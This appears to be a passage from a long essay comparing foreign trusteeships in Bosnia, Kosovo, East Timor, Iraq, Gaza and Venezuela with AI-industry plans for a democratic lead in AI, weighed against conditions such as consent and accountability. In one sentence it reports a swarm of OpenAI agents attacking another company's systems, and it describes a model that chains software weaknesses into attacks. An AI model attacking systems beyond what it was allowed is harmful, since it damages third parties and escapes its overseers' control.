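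In December 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and organizations supporting the Dayton peace agreement, met in Bonn and let the High Representative in Bosnia impose laws and dismiss officials. High Representatives used these "Bonn powers" 31 times in 1998. Knaus and Martin count 54 decisions in 2001 and 153 in 2002. By the end of 2002 more than a hundred people had lost their posts. Paddy Ashdown, the British High Representative from 2002 to 2006, dismissed 60 elected politicians on one day in June 2004, according to Harvard's Belfer Center.

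Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin, who ran a research institute in Berlin and Sarajevo, compared this system to British India. They found that the High Representative could remove a president or a judge, who then had no appeal to any independent body. He answered only to the Peace Implementation Council, whose meetings he chaired and whose reports his office usually drafted. In 1999 he dismissed Mile Marceta, the elected Serb mayor of Drvar, who had campaigned for refugees to return. Croat extremists had beaten Marceta, and the official reason for his dismissal was that the attack and further threats kept him from doing his job.

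The office could lower its own standards of proof, as it did with judges. In 2000 it set up a system for investigating complaints, which led to the dismissal of only six judges and prosecutors. It then made all judges and prosecutors resign and reapply, including judges who had passed an earlier review and been promised posts for life. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization, protested that this disciplined judges without the usual safeguards.

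Knaus and Martin acknowledged that Bosnia's foreign administration, unlike a colonial one, began with a peace treaty that the Bosnian side had signed. But the treaty did not expressly allow the High Representative to dismiss elected leaders. Foreign governments announced this power two years later, relying on his authority to interpret the agreement. The treaty is therefore better evidence of consent to the office than to its later powers.

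Perry (2003), in *Bosnia, an Intellectual Raj*, replied that the lack of protest suggested most Bosnians tacitly agreed. There was some open support, and one Sarajevo commentator wished the High Representative could have won the election. But judges who could lose their posts had a reason to keep quiet. Transitions Online's *Dubious Democracy by Fiat* complained that Bosnians were missing from the debate.

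Foreign rule brought benefits to Bosnia. The High Representative introduced common car number plates, which made it safer to drive between the two parts of the country, and imposed property laws that helped many refugees recover their homes. By the end of 2003, the authorities had settled more than 90% of about 200,000 claims. Bosnia has not returned to war. In *What I Learned in Bosnia*, Ashdown thought the foreigners' mistake had been to hold elections before establishing the rule of law.

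The evidence that this rule taught Bosnians to govern themselves is much weaker. In November 2000 a coalition that foreign governments had favoured won enough seats to take power. The day after the election the High Representative imposed ten laws. Some of the coalition's parties then agreed to govern only if he would take responsibility for controversial policies. They could hold office without defending hard decisions to voters, even though representative government is supposed to teach politicians to defend such decisions.

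Knaus and Martin preferred limited emergency powers of the kind Machiavelli praised in ancient Rome, which appointed a dictator for a short time to deal with a specific danger. On that model, it is easy to defend the seizure of Serb television transmitters in 1997 to stop broadcasts that incited violence, but not the imposition of laws on weights and measures.

The Peace Implementation Council planned to close the High Representative's office in 2007 but kept it open. In 2008 it set five objectives and two conditions for closure, and kept the right to judge whether Bosnia had met them. The office was still open in 2025, thirty years after Dayton. In July 2023 the High Representative, Christian Schmidt, made it a crime to defy his decisions. Milorad Dodik, president of the Serb republic, defied them within days. A Bosnian court convicted him in February 2025 and banned him from politics for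 six years, and he lost his appeal that August. Unlike the officials dismissed earlier, Dodik had a trial, but a foreign official had written the offence into Bosnian law to protect his own authority.

### Kosovo, East Timor and Iraq

| Territory | Mandate | Foreign government | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo | Security Council Resolution 1244 (June 1999), which left its final status open | UN administration from 1999, which began sharing power with elected institutions in 2001 | Declared independence in 2008; foreign supervision ended in 2012, but a UN mission remained |
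| East Timor | Security Council Resolution 1272 (October 1999), after 78.5 per cent voted for independence from Indonesia | UN administration, 1999–2002 | Independence in May 2002 |
| Iraq | American-led invasion; the Security Council then recognized the United States and Britain as occupying powers | Coalition Provisional Authority, 2003–04 | Handover to an appointed Iraqi government in June 2004; American troops stayed until 2011 |

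In Kosovo, UN officials told Fearon and Laitin that the administration had no end goal. They feared that naming one would break the settlement, because most Kosovo Albanians wanted independence and Serbia refused it. The UN later said that Kosovo must meet standards of government before anyone discussed its status. Riots killed nineteen people in March 2004, and talks on status began less than two years later, although Kosovo had not met all the standards. The UN mission had immunity from local courts. In 2002 Kosovo's ombudsman, whom the mission had appointed, complained that the mission had removed people from the protection of the human rights law that had justified its arrival.

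East Timor is arguably the case that best met the conditions of consent and an end to foreign rule. Its people had voted for independence and knew that the UN was there to prepare for it. Timorese leaders still complained that foreigners gave them too small a role in the administration, and in 2000 the UN brought them into a joint cabinet. In 2006 fighting between parts of the army and police drove more than 100,000 people from their homes. The government invited foreign troops back but continued to govern, and power has since changed hands peacefully at elections. The 2006 collapse is evidence that the UN had built too little before it left, but not that it should have kept control.

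In Iraq the American administrator, Paul Bremer, dissolved the army and barred senior members of the ruling party from public jobs within two weeks of arriving. Iraqis could not overrule or dismiss him. The Americans first planned for appointed Iraqis to write a constitution, but the country's leading Shia cleric, Ali al-Sistani, insisted on an elected assembly, and Iraqis voted for one in January 2005. Some of the pressure for democracy therefore came from the people the occupation was supposed to teach it to. Bremer left Baghdad on 28 June 2004, as MERIP recounts. Iraq has held regular elections since, but more than 100,000 civilians died violently between the invasion and the American withdrawal in 2011. The quick handover did not undo the harm done by the invasion or by Bremer's early decisions.

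### Whether imposed governments become democratic

Individual cases are easy to cherry-pick. Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten (2013), in *Forced to Be Free?*, examined seventy twentieth-century cases in which foreign states overthrew and replaced a government. Because countries that suffer invasion may differ from others to begin with, Downes and Monten matched them with similar countries where no foreign state had done this, and compared how democratic each became.

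On average, foreign intervention did not make countries more democratic. Replacing one leader with another achieved little. Interveners who also built democratic institutions, for instance by organizing elections, succeeded only in countries that were already relatively rich, had no deep ethnic divisions, and had some experience of representative government.

Germany and Japan fit this pattern. The many failures would not have surprised Mill, who doubted that a people could keep a freedom others had won for it. Matching can account only for differences that researchers can measure, and there are few successes to study. Still, the finding is a problem for paternalists, because foreign rulers seem best at establishing democracy in countries that already have most of what they need to govern themselves, where the claim of incapacity is weakest.

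Research on peace operations is more encouraging. Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis (2000), in *International Peacebuilding*, studied 124 civil wars since 1945 and judged each country two years after its war ended. Countries with UN operations were more likely to be at peace and to have some political freedom, after allowing for factors such as the deadliness of the war and the country's wealth. But the warring sides had agreed to most of these operations, which monitored ceasefires, retrained police or ran elections rather than taking over the government. The findings are good evidence for foreign help, and they make it harder to justify foreign rule as necessary.

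### Gaza and Venezuela

On 17 November 2025, the Security Council approved another foreign administration for Gaza, after two years of war between Israel and Hamas had destroyed much of the territory. Thirteen members voted for Resolution 2803, while Russia and China abstained. The Council welcomed a Board of Peace, chaired by President Donald Trump, as a "transitional administration" and authorized an international force. Under the Board, a committee of Palestinian experts would run daily services.

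The Board of Peace has little formal accountability. The UN Security Council asked it for a written report every six months, but neither the Council nor Gazans can dismiss the Board's chairman. The Board's charter, which Trump signed in January 2026, lets him name his own successor as chairman. It also exempts states that pay more than $1 billion in the first year from the three-year limit on membership.

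The Council authorized the arrangement until the end of 2027 and can extend it. It also tied the Board's role to the satisfactory completion of reforms by the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, but did not specify who would judge whether the reforms were complete. Even then, under the resolution, conditions only "may finally be in place" for a path to statehood. The Authority welcomed the resolution and Hamas rejected it, but Gazans had not voted in a parliamentary election since 2006. A defender can argue that Israel would have accepted no other government that donors were willing to fund. That may be true, but it does not show that Palestinians were incapable of governing Gaza.

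American officials gave several reasons for intervening in Venezuela, only one of them paternalist. On 3 January 2026, American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro and took him to New York to face drug charges. Secretary of State Marco Rubio presented the raid as law enforcement and said the United States would not let its adversaries use Venezuela as a base. Trump said American companies would rebuild the oil industry. He also said that the United States would "run the country" until a safe transition, because it could not risk a successor who did not have the good of Venezuelans in mind.

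This last reason is paternalist, since Trump proposed to judge on Venezuelans' behalf who should govern them. It is hard to justify by claiming that Venezuelans were incapable of choosing for themselves. Tally sheets that the opposition collected from most polling stations in the 2024 election showed that its candidate, Edmundo González, had beaten Maduro by about two to one. Instead of working with González, Trump worked with Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, who became acting president.

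Rubio said that Washington would direct policy through its control of Venezuela's oil exports rather than govern from day to day. This made the arrangement closer to hegemony than to trusteeship. He described three stages (stabilization, recovery and transition) but set no date for an election. Asked that month whether American oversight would last a year, Trump said he expected it to last much longer.

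## Whether plans for a democratic lead in AI repeat the colonial argument

Rubio's plan for Venezuela depended on control of its oil. Since 2024, several AI industry leaders have proposed that democracies gain control of another resource, advanced AI. They want a few states to have a lead large enough to set rules for the rest, partly for the good of the rest. None of them wants to govern a foreign people, but their argument is close enough to the colonial one to test against the six conditions.

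### What the plans propose

Amodei described the best-known version in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". In a passage quoted in Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he wanted a coalition of democracies to gain "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI. By powerful AI, Amodei means systems that outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. The coalition would expand quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority (the "stick") and share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy "to promote democracy" (the "carrot"). Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off giving up competition with democracies than facing a stronger enemy. He called the strategy an "entente" and hoped it might lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year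 the Soviet Union collapsed.

He and his company developed the plan in four texts in 2026:

| Date | Text | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| January | "The Adolescence of Technology" | The dangers of AI in the hands of autocrats, and limits on what democracies may do with it |
| May | Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 | A target for the lead, 12 to 24 months |
| June | "Policy on the AI Exponential" | The coalition's terms of membership |
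| September | "We Must Pace the Frontier" | A slower pace, and talks with authoritarian governments |

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios. In the one it prefers, American models are one to two years ahead of China's and the gap is widening, democracies set the rules for AI, and American AI is "the backbone of the global economy". In the other, Chinese models are only months behind, cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries, and authoritarian governments shape the rules.

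Under the plan Amodei described in June, coalition members would share chips, coordinate safety rules, defend one another and renounce AI-powered repression. They would try to make membership "more and more attractive" and staying out "less and less attractive", while each nation kept "full authority over its own affairs". Democracies would join first, followed by other countries "prepared to meet the coalition's standards". He hoped the whole world would eventually belong.

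By September Amodei had become convinced that AI was advancing too fast, partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems in July. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, agreed limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The third step requires China's agreement. But he still urged democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" and to sell China no advanced chips, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

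The American government also wants a lead, but more for the United States than for democracy. Anthropic quotes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, on "promoting the export of the American AI technology stack", meaning chips, models and related software. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins". Pax Silica, the coalition his government has built, includes monarchies.

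Others in the industry have made similar arguments. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance and the West would not. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called in July 2024 for an American-led coalition of like-minded countries, and wrote in the *Washington Post* that leading in AI meant exporting values as well as technology.

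### Reasons of defence and reasons of improvement

Most of the reasons in these texts are defensive. Amodei compares a war between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind to Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. Anthropic gives a more immediate example. In April 2026 it released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. The model can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone repaired the weaknesses.

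Anthropic also fears a close race. If Chinese and American companies were evenly matched, each would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. This argument would apply equally if both countries were democracies.

Repression is harder to classify. When China sells surveillance systems to other autocrats, it helps harm people outside its borders. But in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also argues that even a stable balance of power would not be good enough, because each power could use AI to repress its own population, and citizens without powerful AI could not resist. He concludes that it is important to prevent AI-enabled autocracy even where it threatens no other country.

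Protecting foreigners from their own government goes beyond self-defence, but it need not be paternalist. Helping Chinese citizens escape surveillance they hate overrides only their government's will. Walzer's exceptions for massacre and enslavement rest on a similar idea, although he would not have extended them to every repressive state. But nobody can hold a free vote in China to find out what its citizens want, so outsiders have to guess.

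Paternalist reasons appear where the plans move from preventing harm to shaping other societies. The entente would reward countries for supporting the promotion of democracy. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary on the 2024 essay, identifies the new element in his plan as offering autocracies the benefits of AI so that they stop competing, then using the same technology to defeat their censorship. Anthropic wants democracies to write the rules that help determine whose interests AI around the world "ultimately serves". Altman's plan to export values is another example.

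Sharing a new drug with a poor country is not paternalist if the country can turn it down, but it becomes paternalist if the donor withholds the drug until the country adopts a form of government the donor thinks would be better for it.

If China accepted limits on military AI that inspectors could verify, and stopped selling surveillance systems abroad, most of the defensive reasons for denying it chips would disappear, even if it remained a one-party state that censored its own citizens. Anyone who still wanted to deny it chips until it held elections would be acting for what they saw as the good of the Chinese. Amodei's June terms fall between these positions, because he asks members to reject AI-powered repression but does not say that every member must hold elections.

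### The six conditions applied

Nobody proposing these plans claims that the Chinese are incapable of governing themselves. Amodei writes that they are the people most likely to suffer AI-enabled repression and "have no voice in the actions of their government". Mill, by contrast, thought that the peoples he called barbarous lacked the capacity for self-government. This is a large difference, but it protects a people from foreign rule less than one might expect. Mill also blamed a bad ruler when he defended the annexation of Awadh, which removed the people's government as well as their king.

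The closest parallel to the colonial claim that some peoples could not govern themselves is a theory of history. Amodei raises the possibility, without fully adopting it, that people can no longer accept autocracy once powerful AI exists, just as feudalism became unworkable after the industrial revolution. James Mill also placed societies along a single path, but he concluded that those at the back needed a despot, whereas Amodei's theory implies that nobody should have to live under one. Amodei is also more willing than most colonial writers to apply the test to his own side. He ranks democracies with advanced AI as the second most worrying group of powers, after the Chinese Communist Party, and notes that some of them are already losing the safeguards that stop a government from turning its army on its citizens.

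Colonial rulers argued that their methods were necessary because nothing milder would improve the people they ruled, while advocates of a democratic lead in AI mostly argue that nothing milder would remove a threat. Amodei writes that the only way to respond to autocratic threats, at some level, is "to match and outclass them militarily". But a country that only needs to deter an attack can match its opponent without outclassing it. Amodei argues for outclassing autocracies because AI increasingly helps to build better AI, so a small lead might grow until nobody could catch up. If someone is going to have such a lead, he wants it to be democracies.

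Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that democracies must be able to defend themselves, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. These are fair questions that the texts only partly answer. Needing to avoid falling behind does not mean needing to be two years ahead. To justify a lead that wide, Anthropic also claims that it would give democracies time to set rules and companies time to test their models.

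The likeness is strongest on accountability. Anthropic wants responsibility for the rules of AI to rest with "democratically elected governments", but American voters elect only their own government. A farmer in Kenya whose bank uses an American model to decide on loans would live with choices made by people she can't vote out. Mill called that kind of rule despotism. She would still have a Kenyan government that could regulate the bank, which is much more protection than a Bengali had in 1770. But Amodei describes no council or court through which countries outside the coalition could challenge its rules.

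The advice also comes from an interested party. Anthropic sells AI and recommends that the government promote exports of American AI and restrict supplies to Chinese competitors. Consuls in Shanghai had a similar interest when they judged Chinese courts, but the interest does not prove the judgment wrong in either case. Amodei admits that his position is awkward, and he lists AI companies among the possible abusers of power and named the East India Company as a warning.

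The benefits Amodei promises, such as faster drug development, would be easier to verify than a rise in civilization. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports two estimates of what AI might do for poorer countries. The International Monetary Fund says AI could make sub-Saharan Africa's economy about 4 per cent larger over a decade, in the right circumstances. The World Bank speaks of a century's development in ten years, if countries quickly improve their electricity, internet connections and skills. The gap between the two forecasts shows how little anyone knows, and both depend on much besides access to models. Amodei suggests that members could coordinate to bring AI's benefits to developing countries, and mentions harmonizing the approval of medicines. He sets no budget or target, which matters because colonial governments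 also promised schools, and their budgets were better evidence of their priorities than their speeches.

Downes and Monten found that governments installed by foreigners seldom become democratic, which casts doubt on the entente's hope of spreading democracy. Helping citizens get around a censor differs from installing a government because it leaves them to decide what to do with what they read. It is closer to the moral support that Mill allowed than to the foreign rule he defended.

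The condition that foreign rule must end has no exact counterpart, since the coalition would not send governors to other countries. Its exclusion of outsiders and its lead could both end, however. A country's exclusion would end when it met the coalition's standards, but Amodei does not say who would judge whether it had. If existing members did, an applicant would depend on their judgment, as Japan depended on that of the treaty powers.

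The lead seems to have become less temporary as the plan developed. In 2024 Amodei thought even a brief lead would help. In 2026 Anthropic described a cycle in which "the lead strengthens the coalition, the coalition strengthens the lead", and neither he nor the company names a point at which democracies should let others catch up. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argues that China will not sign a deal to slow AI that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to obtain a mutual deal.

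Defenders of a democratic lead can answer that being a year or two behind is a mild form of inferiority. In Anthropic's preferred scenario, China gets the AI capabilities of 2028 in 2029 or 2030, whereas no Algerian in 1850 could expect to have a Frenchman's rights within two years. This answer is weaker if AI speeds up its own development as much as Amodei expects, because a country two years behind might then never meaningfully catch up.

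The plans differ most from colonial rule on consent. Ferry dismissed the question, whereas Amodei wants countries to decide for themselves whether to join. How free that decision is depends on what happens to countries that refuse.

### A coalition that countries can decline

States often form groups that reserve benefits for their members. Countries that want to join the European Union have to adopt thousands of pages of law they had no part in writing, and few people call this imperialism. Once they join, they vote on new laws, and they can leave, as Britain did. A country that never applies goes without the benefits of membership but can still trade with members.

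Amodei's coalition could work in the same way, and his promise that nations would keep authority over their own affairs suggests that he intends something like this. But he says in one sentence that members would deny chips to "adversaries", and in another that they would deny them to "those outside it". If the coalition denied chips only to adversaries, Brazil or Indonesia could decline to join and still buy them. If it denied them to all outsiders, its members would have agreed to withhold goods that both countries can now buy on the open market. That would penalize countries for declining, and a government that joined to avoid the penalty would have consented under pressure.

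On Renzo's view, the coalition would still not be colonial, because the government itself would decide whether to sign. It might be unjust, particularly if the penalties fell on countries that threatened nobody.

Outsiders are also freer to refuse when they can buy from someone else. NDTV reports that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, and that Washington rushed to make a counteroffer. Egypt gained bargaining power because two suppliers wanted its business. McFaul's *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* takes a position between containing China and cooperating with it completely. He expects developing countries that rely on Chinese goods and investment to reject a division of the world into two economic blocs. He writes that lectures from Washington will not persuade anyone if Chinese firms offer cheaper models, especially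 if the Americans have no alternative.

McFaul's advice would leave those countries with much more choice than Anthropic's preferred scenario, in which Chinese AI firms compete for customers only in "a narrow group of autocracies". The firms might lose customers elsewhere fairly, by having worse products, but Anthropic also wants export controls to hold them back.

A coalition would come close to meeting the condition of consent if new members could vote on its rules, any member could leave without punishment, and neutral countries could buy chips for hospitals, banks and universities. Amodei's plan is compatible with these terms, but he has not proposed them.

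### A lead large enough to dictate

Amodei's comparisons suggest that the coalition might not stay a club. Besides the marines and the swordsmen, he imagines one country's military having sole control of powerful AI, and compares the conflict to a war between humans and mice. If a lead in AI gave anything like that advantage, other nations would keep authority over their own affairs only as long as the leader let them. On the republican view, this dependence is domination even if the leader behaves well.

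In Anthropic's preferred scenario, every company at the frontier of AI is American, so most members of the democratic coalition, such as Belgium and Japan, would depend on decisions in Washington almost as much as countries outside it would. Kristol and Kagan may be right that most major powers prefer American leadership, and some may feel the same about AI, but preferring American leadership to the alternatives would not give them control over it.

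Influence could also come from dependence, without any threat of force. If a country ran its hospitals, tax office and electricity grid on one foreign company's models, its ministers would hesitate to annoy the government that could order the company to switch the models off. Anthropic warns that data centres built by Huawei and Alibaba would give Beijing "significant influence over those markets", but American data centres would give Washington the same kind of influence.

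This creates a dilemma for defenders of the plan. The more powerful AI turns out to be, the stronger their defensive reasons, but the harder it becomes for anyone to refuse the leader's terms. If AI turns out to be about as important as earlier major technologies, countries can bear the consequences of declining to join, but democracies then have much less need of a two-year lead.

Supporters of a democratic lead can best answer the colonial comparison by arguing that some country will lead in any case. If the choice is between a democracy with courts, elections and a free press and a one-party state that already uses AI against its minorities, they would rather live under the democracy's influence, and so would many people in weaker countries. Mill defended the East India Company in a similar way, and so did the Americans who feared that a worse empire would take the Philippines. The argument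 is strong when the worse power really is the only alternative. Schurz proposed another option for the Philippines, which was to make them neutral. The equivalent for AI would be an agreement that limits both sides, which Amodei now wants to attempt. Even if no agreement is possible, the argument justifies staying ahead of China but doesn't explain why Kenya should have no part in writing the rules.

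### Critics of the plans, and the replies

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also works on AI safety, objects to the race itself. He calls the race to build AI that can do essentially all human cognitive work a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. Companies are closer to building such systems than to controlling them, he argues, and both sides lose if either builds a system it can't control. He wants each country to adopt safety standards out of self-interest, allow AI tools that meet them, and forbid more general systems until their makers can prove them controllable.

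Tegmark does not compare the entente with colonial rule, and his own plan would put no less pressure on weaker countries. He expects that once the United States and China have adopted standards, they will have an incentive for "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world" into doing the same, so that companies cannot escape to places with weak or corrupt governments. He justifies this as protecting everyone from dangerous AI, so it is not paternalism, but most of the world would still have to accept rules made by two powers.

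Anthropic answers the charge of racing by arguing that a company with a comfortable lead can be cautious, whereas two companies that are level will both neglect safety. It also thinks China would be more willing to discuss safety with the United States if the United States were far ahead. Events have nonetheless led Amodei to move somewhat closer to Tegmark's position. In 2024 he wanted the coalition to scale quickly, but by September 2026 he was writing that "we must slow the pace". The two still disagree about whether democracies need to be ahead while they slow down.

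In Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a response to "The Adolescence of Technology", Nathan Robinson criticizes the division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. He argues that a government's treatment of its own citizens does not show whether it endangers anyone else, so the test should be whether a state is aggressive. He thinks the United States is more aggressive than China, citing the Vietnam War, the wars that followed the attacks of 2001 and the seizure of Venezuela's president. He adds that measures one state considers defensive can look to another like preparations for attack, leading it to arm itself too. Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, doubts in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger".

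Robinson is right that an argument from self-defence has to concern what a state does to others. His conclusion that China is more trustworthy than the United States is less convincing, because the conduct of a state that has never had an overwhelming lead is poor evidence of what it would do with one. Diderot's remark about the tame tiger that returns to the jungle applies to both governments. Amodei can also reply that he does not treat democracies as simply good. He wants to ban them from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, and from using fully autonomous weapons in domestic policing. But these limits mostly protect a democracy's own citizens, and Robinson's complaint is about what the United States does abroad. Robinson calls Trump an imperialist, but he doesn't compare the coalition with colonial rule.

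Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, comes closest to the condition of accountability. He welcomes Amodei's call for binding regulation at home but objects to the international half of the plan. A virus designed with the help of AI would not stop at the coalition's borders, so inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, including countries the coalition distrusts. Governments are also more likely to obey rules they helped to make. He points out that Amodei's essay mentions the developing world only once, as a recipient of benefits, although hospitals and computer networks there are among the most exposed. He argues that a coalition claiming authority because its members are democracies weakens that claim when it shuts others out of making the rules.

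Ryan would start with a United Nations process on how to verify what countries do with advanced AI, and would give the most exposed states a central part in setting standards. His models are the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the agency that inspects nuclear sites, both designed for rivals as well as friends. He concedes that inspection is hard to agree on, and notes that the United States rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons in 2001, which ended talks on it.

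Defenders can reply that a small group can act in months while a process open to nearly two hundred states takes years, and that Amodei invites the others to join later. The nuclear precedent is also less equal than Ryan implies, because the treaty recognizes only five states as nuclear powers and requires all other members to do without the weapons. But Amodei himself compared his offer to share AI's benefits to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. That proposal led to the inspection agency that Ryan admires, and the Soviet Union was a founding member. Amodei's precedent therefore supports including rivals from the start.

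Like Tegmark and Robinson, Ryan makes no comparison with colonial rule. Two networks of campaigners, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, do so in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). They say that AI has strengthened "the neocolonial structures of development", and that poorer countries supply the labour, minerals, land, energy and water for systems they neither control nor profit from. They accuse American and Chinese corporations, not a coalition of democracies. By their figures, these corporations control more than 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity. Nkrumah made much the same charge against mining companies. The networks' charge would apply to the coalition to the extent that its members relied on those corporations, and it applies equally to the cheap Chinese data centres that Anthropic fears.

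Governments took up the question at the United Nations in September 2026. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the General Assembly's debate, said that 128 delegations had raised AI, compared with five four years earlier. The Straits Times also quotes Prime Minister John Briceño of Belize warning that badly governed AI could leave developing countries dependent on "technologies and rules designed elsewhere". Trump told the same meeting that the dangers of AI were vastly overblown. His view is a problem for Amodei's proposal because the coalition would need American support to enforce its safety rules.

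Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, spoke in a Security Council session that Altman and Amodei also addressed. She said that developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards and norms" that they had too little part in shaping. She did not call this colonialism in the remarks the newspaper reports, but she warned against reproducing the economic imbalances of earlier decades. Amodei has written that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and his coalition would be open to the Congo once it met the standards. But if the founding members write those standards before the Congo can join, it will not have the part in shaping them that Wagner asked for.
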